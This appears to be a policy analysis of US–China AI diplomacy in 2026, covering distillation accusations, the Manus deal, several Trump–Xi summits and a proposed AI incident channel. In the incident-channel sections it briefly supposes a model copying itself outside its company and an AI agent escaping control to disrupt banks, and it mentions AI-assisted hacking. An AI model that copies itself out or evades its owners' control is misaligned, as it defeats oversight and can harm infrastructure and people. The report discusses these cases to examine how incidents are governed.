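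In June, Xu explained the accusations by saying that independent Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot distil because they lack data, while laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi, and its count for Alibaba is far higher than any it published for an independent laboratory. Alibaba may have used Claude heavily without needing to, but the accusation makes lack of data a less complete explanation for distillation.

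Some Chinese scholars also concede that distillation matters. The Fudan scholars expect American countermeasures to raise costs late in training and to leave "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data", at least for a while. Companies that gained almost nothing from American models would face no such gap. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned in 2024 that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

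### What evidence would settle the matter

American companies' stronger defences now offer an imperfect test of China's answer. The Business Times linked the delay of Z.AI's flagship model partly to these defences, but Washington restricted Chinese access to rented chips in the same month, so either could explain later delays.

The two causes should still have different effects. A chip shortage would slow a laboratory's work on almost everything, while losing Claude's answers should do the most damage to the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted, especially coding and agents' use of software tools. Washington's case would be much stronger if Chinese models fell behind mainly in those skills, but keeping pace in them would suggest that Millidge and Lambert are right.

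Using data it already has, Anthropic could also train one copy of an open-weight model on the answers it says MiniMax collected, train another without them, and publish a comparison of the two. This would show how much those answers could improve a model, though not what MiniMax did with them.

Chinese companies could answer the accusations more directly by publishing where their training data came from. MOFCOM complains that Washington has shown no evidence, but Chinese regulators are much better placed than American ones to ask Moonshot for its records.

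## What was the Beijing summit expected to do about AI, and were the April moves aimed at it?

Before the summit, most observers expected it to steady relations and, on AI, to produce at most a channel for discussing the technology's dangers. The April moves grew out of work both sides had begun months earlier. An unnamed source said Beijing also wanted the Manus order as leverage for the summit, but no similar evidence has emerged about the White House memorandum. The summit's influence is easier to see in the measures Washington held back.

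### Why the visit moved to May

Trump originally planned to be in Beijing from 31 March to 2 April, though Beijing had never publicly confirmed the dates. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and in mid-March he postponed the trip, saying it would take place in "about five or six weeks", according to Reuters' *Trump postpones trip to Beijing as Iran war delays China reset* (2026). He said he needed to be in Washington during the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had also wanted to know before leaving whether Beijing would help secure the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for Gulf oil. The paper also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was preparing the summit with Vice Premier He Lifeng, denied a connection with Iran and said any delay would be due to "logistics".

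On 25 March the White House announced new dates for the summit, 14 and 15 May, as Madhani (2026) reported in *After delay due to Iran war, Trump will travel to Beijing*. The Iran war was still unresolved a week before the meeting, and Bloomberg's *Trump-Xi Summit Stays on Track Despite China’s Iran Concerns* (2026) described Chinese officials as uneasy about going ahead.

### What each government wanted

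*Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (Rapp and Yoeli, 2026) lists three American aims: a steady supply of rare earths, a "board of trade" for goods that raise no security concerns, and Chinese promises to buy American products. According to *Trump and China's Xi set for talks spanning Iran, nuclear, trade* (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026), US officials who briefed reporters on 10 May expected China to buy Boeing aircraft, farm goods and energy. They were confident that the two sides would eventually extend the trade truce, though not necessarily that week. They also wanted China to press Iran to make a deal, and they wanted talks with China on nuclear weapons, which Beijing had privately refused.

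Chinese purchases would help Trump before the November midterm elections because American farmers had lost export markets. But Chinese promises to buy or invest have a poor record. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *At the Trump-Xi Summit, China Will Have the Upper Hand*, Rush Doshi recalls that Trump's 2017 visit to Beijing produced an $83.7 billion investment memorandum for West Virginia. The sum was more than the state's annual output, and the investment never came.

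Legarda and Gunter (2026) argue in *Xi seeks to buy time as he meets Trump in Beijing* that Xi mainly wanted time to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology, and hoped to stop Washington from raising tariffs or tightening export controls again in the meantime. He also wanted Trump to make concessions on Taiwan. The Trump administration had approved $11 billion of arms for the island in December but had not delivered them, and Trump said just before the summit that he would discuss the package with Xi. Chinese scholars suggested that Beijing would ask Trump to say that the United States opposes Taiwanese independence, which would go further than the official American policy of not supporting it.

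Few analysts expected the summit to settle these disputes. Legarda and Gunter point out that Xi would have had to change China's export-dependent economic model to close the trade gap that bothered Trump. Each government could also do the other serious damage, which gave both a reason to keep the truce. Because Trump and Xi expected to meet three more times in 2026, they could leave the hard questions for later.

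Analysts disagreed about who was in the stronger position. The CFR forecasters mostly thought China was, partly because the United States needed rare earths to replace the missiles it was firing in the Middle East. Legarda and Gunter put Trump "in the driver's seat" on the agenda, since Washington still controlled many of the tariffs and export limits in dispute.

### Where AI stood on the agenda

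Chen reported for Reuters on 13 May that Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi for the first time, but that two US officials thought substantive commitments were unlikely. The officials wanted what one of them called "a channel of communication", but had not decided what form it should take.

The interest in talks was recent. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point for the effort to restart talks. Anthropic gave selected organisations, none of them Chinese, access so that they could repair their systems, and it turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. China therefore had reason to worry about attacks that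 used Mythos, and the United States about what Chinese models would soon be able to do.

By 6 May the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). A source told Chen that China had suggested vice finance minister Liao Min as Bessent's counterpart. Expectations were low partly because neither the Treasury nor the Chinese finance ministry specialises in AI.

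Another was the failure of the only previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks and China sent diplomats who wanted US export controls lifted. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote that a second attempt could go better because Chinese researchers now take such risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's. Singer proposed starting with how to test models, while keeping secret any details that could help someone misuse them.

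Chris McGuire, another of the CFR forecasters, also favoured talks limited to safety but doubted that Beijing would keep its promises. He wanted Washington to close every gap in its chip controls to widen the American lead in AI from about eight months to 18 or 24. He thought China would then have more reason to negotiate and to fear being caught cheating. Singer's example shows that Chinese scientists share some American concerns, but it is weak evidence of whether their government would honour an agreement. McGuire's plan would have delayed any firm agreement until the United States had a far larger lead than it did.

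Both rejected "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Beijing saw safety and export controls as harder to separate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Chen that China probably hoped Washington would distinguish between governing AI and containing China's technology. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, suggested a no-blame hotline for reporting suspected AI incidents. The two countries already had a military hotline, but US officials complained that China often failed to answer it.

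The choice of delegates encouraged speculation about chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined so late that he boarded in Alaska, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. Kratsios also went, three weeks after signing the memorandum accusing Chinese companies. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, later said the two sides had not discussed chip controls.

### Who approved the April moves

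Alper and Khanna reported for Reuters that the Financial Times was first to report NSTM-4, which then appeared on social media. They don't say who in the White House besides Kratsios cleared the memorandum, or when. This is a serious gap, because a memorandum that Trump's summit team had approved would mean something different from one that surprised them.

China's National Security Commission, which Xi leads, called Manus's sale to Meta a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base, according to OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation. The commission reached this opinion soon after the companies announced the deal in December, and regulators from several agencies then began reviewing the sale. The account comes from two people who learned of the opinion later.

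Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported that by March the NDRC was questioning the founders about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. The NDRC was therefore already pursuing the case under investment law at least a month before it issued the April order. It remains unknown who gave final approval for the order and on what day.

### Separate processes that finished together

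The record largely shows that each move had its own history and can be explained without the summit, as would be expected if the moves were unrelated. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the consultancy had predicted in January that there would be an intervention. The American companies made their complaints in February, and H.R. 8283 reached the House on 15 April.

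NSTM-4 and the Manus order came within four days of each other, which could be a coincidence. If each had been issued on a random day from 1 March to 13 May, they would have fallen that close together about 12% of the time. Washington and Beijing also took many other steps that spring, so some pair of them was likely to fall close together.

But the moves within each country were connected. Kratsios issued his memorandum the day after the House committee's vote and the day before the State Department's cable, and all three dealt with the same subject. Beijing's guidance on American capital followed from its anger over Manus. That leaves one coincidence to explain, which is that the American group of moves and the Chinese group came at about the same time.

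The Chinese review procedure does not explain why the order came on 27 April. The three stages of a security review can last 105 working days in total, before any extension, and the NDRC has not said when this one began. Officials could probably have waited until after the summit.

### Bargaining before the talks

A government that creates a measure for bargaining should at some point indicate what it would accept in exchange for dropping it. The two countries were bargaining this way over aircraft. China wanted Boeing planes and spare parts, and Washington said it needed Chinese yttrium, a rare earth, to make jet engines (Chu, 2026, *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit*).

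The best evidence that the Manus order was a bargaining move comes from a source familiar with Beijing's decision, who told the Financial Times that the order was about sending a signal and "building leverage ahead of the Xi-Trump summit" (quoted in Bereziuk's *China blocks Metaʼs $2 billion deal to buy AI startup “Manus”*). But the source also called it "clearly aimed at stopping further deals", which Beijing would have wanted even without a summit. O’Melveny called the timing "hardly accidental", but connected it with the wider competition over AI.

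No public report shows either government offering to trade the April measures away. The White House responded to the Manus order by promising to defend American technology companies "against undue foreign interference", according to AM 920 The Answer's *China blocks Meta from acquiring startup Manus as global AI rivalry deepens*. It was unclear whether Manus mattered enough to Washington to enter the talks, according to *Xi tests China's reach by blocking Meta deal that's already done*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald. By early May Meta was already preparing to give up Manus, and it finished doing so in August. If Beijing had meant to use the order to bargain with Trump, it should have wanted Meta to wait.

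NSTM-4 also gave Trump little to bargain with, because it imposed nothing that he could lift. He could have offered to drop the threat of future penalties, but there is no report that he did. The MATCH Act, the bill against Chinese access to chipmaking machines, was a better candidate for a trade. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Chen that the summit was a "crucial window" for Beijing to get Washington to stop the bill.

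The postponement also counts against this explanation. If Trump had kept to his original dates, NSTM-4 and the Manus order would have come at least three weeks after he flew home. For the explanation to hold, officials must have either decided to use the moves as leverage only after mid-March or failed to get them ready for the first date.

A looser explanation is that both governments simply wanted to look strong, which could account for tough measures in any month but not for why these came in late April. Joe Mazur of Trivium China described Beijing's thinking to Chu as "if you want peace, prepare for war". Chu (2026), in *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce*, lists measures from November onwards that fit this pattern, including an order that new state-funded data centres use only Chinese AI chips and two sets of rules in April for retaliating against foreign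 pressure.

### Hardliners acting before a thaw

Officials who disliked the coming thaw might have rushed to act before Trump and Xi made tough measures harder to take. If so, the moves would probably have come from people outside the summit preparations, and those in charge would probably have tried to stop or soften them.

Washington did have such a division. Chatham House's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2026) describes Trump as "more doveish on China than almost all his administration". The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters story from February, reports that officials had shelved several measures that could antagonise Beijing. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had published no additions to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. According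 to its sources, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalation.

But pressure over Iran continued. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese refinery in April and four more companies just before the visit (Slodkowski, Chu and Li, 2026).

| American measure | What happened before the summit | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American phone networks | Paused in December 2025 | Officials feared for the trade deal (CSIS) |
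| Ban on China Telecom's American operations, limits on Chinese data-centre equipment | Shelved by February | Avoiding a clash with Beijing (The Standard) |
| Entity List additions, including DeepSeek | Approved in 2025 but not published | Avoiding escalation (Reuters) |
| NSTM-4 | Issued on 23 April | Copying of American models |
| Sanctions on the refinery Hengli | Imposed in April | Purchases of Iranian oil (Slodkowski and colleagues) |
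| Sanctions on two companies in China and two in Hong Kong | Imposed days before the visit | Help with Iranian arms purchases (Slodkowski and colleagues) |

Apart from the Iran sanctions, Washington mostly held back measures that would have cost Chinese companies business and let through a memorandum that did them no direct financial harm. This is equally consistent with hawks using the one outlet they still had and with Trump's team approving the memorandum because it was harmless enough to publish before a summit.

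Two facts favour the second reading. Trump took Kratsios to Beijing, which he would have been unlikely to do if Kratsios had tried to spoil the trip. And Bessent, who was preparing the summit, had threatened in April to punish buyers of Iranian oil, so an official working to improve relations was also applying pressure. The House committee is different, because its members don't need Trump's permission to vote. Many of them want a harder line on China, but the vote does not show that they were trying to pre-empt the summit.

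The hardliner explanation is weakest for Manus. If the Financial Times is right, a body led by Xi condemned the deal four months before the order, so the order hardly defied him. Some Chinese officials did object to aggressive measures, but they were worried about frightening the technology industry. Beijing also showed less restraint than Washington before the summit. It kept its October rare-earth controls suspended, as the truce required, but continued to add other measures and ordered companies to ignore American sanctions on five Chinese refiners.

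Long-running reviews and complaints explain why the April measures existed, but they don't show whether Kratsios or the NDRC chose the final dates with the Beijing summit in mind. Settling that would require knowing when each document was ready and whether anyone asked for it to be held back or released early.

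## What did Trump and Xi agree on AI in Beijing and afterwards?

Trump and Xi agreed on very little about AI in Beijing. China announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on it. The White House confirmed this most clearly in September, when the leaders also approved a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has published rules for the channel or a text of the military understanding, and new restrictions on technology continued to appear during the talks.

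### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Both governments said they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear arms control for a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) says the White House took the phrase from Xi. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, points out that the US government had already adopted "strategic stability" in February, so on that account Xi mainly added "constructive".

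Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that the two governments gave the phrase different meanings. Washington wanted competition calm enough to allow deals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity" and dealt mostly with purchases of aircraft and farm goods. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said stability also meant keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests", which include Taiwan.

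The table combines details from the White House, The Asia Group, Liu and CSIS.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Not mentioned | A dialogue between the two governments, with no date |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The "most important issue" in the relationship |
| Rare earths | China will address American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
| Tariffs | No direct mention | The new trade board will discuss cuts on both sides |
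| Aircraft | China will buy 200 Boeing planes | The purchase comes with an American commitment to keep supplying engines and parts |

Most of these differences are omissions, and each government left out what it had least reason to publicize. The lack of any mention of AI in the American account therefore doesn't show that Trump had rejected a dialogue. Before the summit, US officials had not decided what form the talks would take, and they may still have been undecided when the White House published its account.

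The two meanings of "stability" matter more for AI because a Chinese official could argue that a new American chip rule goes beyond "proper limits", and an American official could answer that Trump never accepted any such limits. The Asia Group thought it unclear whether Washington had in effect promised to continue its freeze on new tariffs, export controls, blacklistings and arms sales to Taiwan.

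The White House called two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the "cornerstone" of the summit. The Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which Liu takes to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls. A company in Meta's position could expect little help from the Board of Investment. Cory Combs of Trivium China told DigiChina that AI investment was obviously sensitive, and the assurances he quotes from Bessent, the board's American chair, concern non-sensitive Chinese investment in the United States. Liu also notes that neither government explained how the board would define control of a company or access to sensitive technology, and Meta's purchase of Manus had raised both questions.

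### What the leaders discussed, according to Trump

CSIS concluded from Trump's remarks to reporters on Air Force One after the summit that he and Xi had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. That could mean anything from a common test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon to a general promise to be careful. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip controls had not come up, which was more surprising because Nvidia's chief executive had joined the delegation and the H200 standoff was unresolved.

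Trump was more forthcoming about hacking. Asked whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, he said he had, and that Xi "talked about attacks that we did in China". He added, "You know, what they do, we do too." CSIS reads this as a sign that Xi turned the conversation towards American hacking. It also sees the remarks as an unusual public concession, since Trump's own intelligence agencies call China the most active cyber threat to the United States.

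The remark matters for AI because Anthropic's Mythos model had revived interest in talks by raising fears of AI-assisted hacking. CSIS also cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which hackers affiliated with China targeted 30 organisations and used AI to do most of the work. If both presidents regard hacking each other as normal, an agreement to limit AI-assisted attacks would have to distinguish spying from sabotage. Nothing made public in May suggests they tried to do so.

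No public account of the summit shows that Trump and Xi discussed distillation or Manus. Neither subject appears in the White House fact sheet or in the comparisons of the two governments' accounts by Liu and The Asia Group. CSIS mentions distillation only as background. Someone may have raised them in private, since Kratsios was in Beijing. But Meta was already preparing to give up Manus, and the White House memorandum on distillation contained no requests to the Chinese government. Distillation came up later, at the Chengdu talks in July.

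### How Washington confirmed the dialogue

About a week after the summit, CSIS noted that China had announced an AI dialogue and the United States had issued no similar statement. The first talks took place four months later, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held a "first dialogue" on AI while in New York for trade negotiations, according to China's Ministry of Commerce.

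Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported on 21 September that Bessent had told CNBC of an agreement to open a hotline for AI safety incidents. He also said senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen in about two months.

The White House confirmed the dialogue in writing late on 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. In both, the two governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

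They also used different names for the technology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's English text uses "AI" throughout. Either Xi accepted the term only for American use, or the White House overstated the agreement. The difference could cause confusion, because an "SI incident" in the researchers' sense would be far rarer than an "AI incident".

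Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The published commitments fit that preference because they require the governments to talk and to warn each other but don't limit what anyone may build or release.

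ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, says Trump and Xi separately agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. China's one-page statement gave few details.

### Who would answer, and what they would report

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, but he did not say who would run it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't cover what would happen after an alert.

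China described the New York talks as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism and planned to handle the follow-up there too, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This would leave AI with Bessent and He, who also negotiate over tariffs and soybeans. Both can reach their presidents quickly, which would be useful in an emergency. But a breakdown in the trade talks could also shut down the AI channel.

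It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel is less settled than the Cold War "red telephone" some people have compared it to, because the US and Soviet governments both knew what a missile launch was.

The fullest public account of what China wanted comes from Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, whose post of early October appears in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved in China's negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so both sides had left the specific problems for November. The post suggests three subjects for those talks:

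- a shared way to classify AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one;
- a broader exchange in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

The second subject would be hard to settle. Suppose an American company discovered that a model it was testing had copied itself to a computer outside the company, and shut the copy down before it did any harm. Beijing would want to know quickly in case other copies existed. Washington might prefer to wait until it knew what had happened, and the company might not want a foreign competitor's government to learn about its unreleased model. A rule that covered only incidents with proven damage would miss this case, but requiring a report of every strange test result would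 produce too many warnings to read.

The channel, as publicly described, also suits accidents better than attacks. According to EconoTimes, Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models. A government is unlikely to report that its own spies used AI to break into the other's power stations. The channel could still help if criminals stole a model, or if one side wanted to tell the other that an attack had not come from its government.

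### Whether the November talks took place

It is not clear whether the dialogue met again as planned. The New York talks seem to be the only meeting officially counted before November, since MOFCOM had called them the first dialogue and both governments' September statements referred to the "next" exchange. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter, assuming that the talks had not been a formal session, asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻.

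Bessent said in his November speech that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round of talks as set for that month. The description was in a photo caption beside Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which suggested that the talks should now turn to what developers must do before they release a system. This overlaps with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods.

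Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves during their hour together on 19 November, and Washington may count this as the promised exchange. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump told reporters they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, but without going into a definition. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its summary doesn't say what the guardrails were. The phrase also doesn't appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), so BigGo's report is weak evidence of a new commitment.

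### Humans and military decisions

Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting the day before that military AI decisions should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

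These versions don't mean the same thing. The first covers every military decision and, read literally, would rule out the guns on many warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The last covers only the start of a major operation, so it would allow a commander to order an attack by a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets.

China's official account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xinhua reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general remark that could apply equally to a chatbot. The claim of a military understanding therefore rests on the American account.

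Xi had reached a narrower agreement with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this. They also said that each country should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but didn't define either word.

The 2026 wording extends human involvement from nuclear weapons to other military action. This would be a large step, since armies are far more likely to use AI in conventional fighting than to let it launch a nuclear missile. It would also be harder to carry out, because leaders can reserve the decision to launch a nuclear strike for themselves, but not the thousands of decisions made each day in a conventional war, some of them within seconds. The wording is also looser, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

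In other respects the new understanding is weaker than the old one. The Lima statement set out one principle that both governments published, whereas Bessent gave several versions of his in a single interview. Neither agreement included a way to check compliance. Checking would be harder than counting missiles, because an inspector can't easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software waited for permission. Even so, Trump's administration has now said publicly that it accepts the principle, and American officers or members of Congress who want limits on autonomous weapons can quote that statement.

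### New restrictions during the talks

The two governments kept putting pressure on each other while they discussed AI, both before the Beijing summit and for the rest of the year. In the run-up to the summit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors revealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

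| Month (2026) | Talks | New pressure |
|---|---|---|
| July | Officials discuss distillation in Chengdu | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 |
| September | Bessent and He hold the first AI talks; Trump and Xi approve the incident channel | Three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation |
| October | Both sides prepare for Shenzhen | China proposes export controls on AI technology; the US Treasury proposes wider limits on investment in China |
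| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Washington restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips |

The Commerce Department announced the November rule three days before Trump and Xi met. Bessent defended both the rule and the military understanding in the same interview. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using, and that Washington had "curtailed" remote access to chips.

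The Asia Group had asked in May about a freeze on new export controls. The rule was a new control, so whatever Trump meant by "strategic stability" didn't prevent his government from issuing one. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal could test the improved relationship.

But Beijing didn't cancel the meeting over the rule. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In 2026 both governments were willing to talk about AI safety without first settling the dispute over chips, a change from the 2024 Geneva talks, where China had pressed Washington to lift its export controls.

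### The case for the channels and the case against them

Bessent says the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For example, if an AI agent escaped its owner's control and began disrupting Chinese banks from an American data centre, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A warning within the hour could stop them from retaliating. The channel costs almost nothing to maintain, so it would be worth having even if it prevented only one such misunderstanding.

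Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News that regular contact between officials and armed forces could make stability last longer than personal diplomacy would. This is a sensible point, because the relationship depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." Officials who already know each other could keep a channel open after the two leaders leave office.

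Other supporters think China now has its own reasons to take part. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told DigiChina that Chinese officials first regarded Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. Later, she said, they began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. She thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. Her colleague Paul Triolo thinks Washington should go further and consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI.

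Triolo's proposal shows how far apart the two sides remain. A model that finds weaknesses for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers, and Bessent regards the American lead in such models as a defence against China. Washington could warn Beijing about a particular flaw without sharing the model that found it, but Beijing would still depend on what American officials chose to pass on. Lee also expects China to tighten rules on AI agents while speeding up their use, because it sees them as a chance to get ahead. Trump is reluctant to add guardrails because he also wants to lead.

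The main argument against the channels is that they may lack substance. The governments agreed to report incidents before agreeing on what counts as one, and US officials already complain that China often fails to answer the military hotline. Before the May summit, Chris McGuire doubted that Beijing would keep its promises on AI safety. Liu sees more value in channels because regular contact can reduce miscalculation, but she asks whether "strategic stability" will restrain the rivalry or merely conceal it. She adds that American allies may worry about the two governments settling questions such as technology controls without them.

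Some critics also suspect that the arrangement favours China. The Asia Group saw Washington's use of Xi's phrase as a sign that the administration was reacting to his view of the relationship, and Liu thinks Xi gained time and recognition in return for purchases he could delay or revise. Later events give this suspicion only limited support. Washington tightened its chip rules in November. On Taiwan, Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" independence, according to Xinhua, which is weaker than the statement of opposition Chinese scholars had hoped for. Xi now says the relationship rests on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which includes the two words the White House had used in May.

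An incident channel could be lopsided in a different way. Because most of the strongest models are American, a rule requiring prompt reports might at first reveal more about American laboratories than Chinese ones. Washington would then give away information in return for warnings it might rarely need. That is a reason to define incidents narrowly and keep technical details out of the alerts. The channel would still be useful, because the United States would also benefit if its warning prevented China from misreading an accident.

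The criticism that the agreement is empty is harder to answer than the criticism that it is one-sided. The governments could answer it by publishing a definition of a serious incident, naming the offices that receive alerts and sending a practice warning to test the line. None of these steps would require either side to give up chips, models or weapons.

### What is planned for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to come first. They still have to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens to the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view", according to AsiaOne.

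Neither government has announced a specific AI agreement for Miami. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", but Xinhua gives no deadline or contents. The plan could include the incident channel. Such plans can take a long time to produce results. The Board of Trade, half of the "cornerstone" announced in May, did not meet until 13 November, and then by video. George Chen, a partner at The Asia Group, told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy, and he thought farm trade would be much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.
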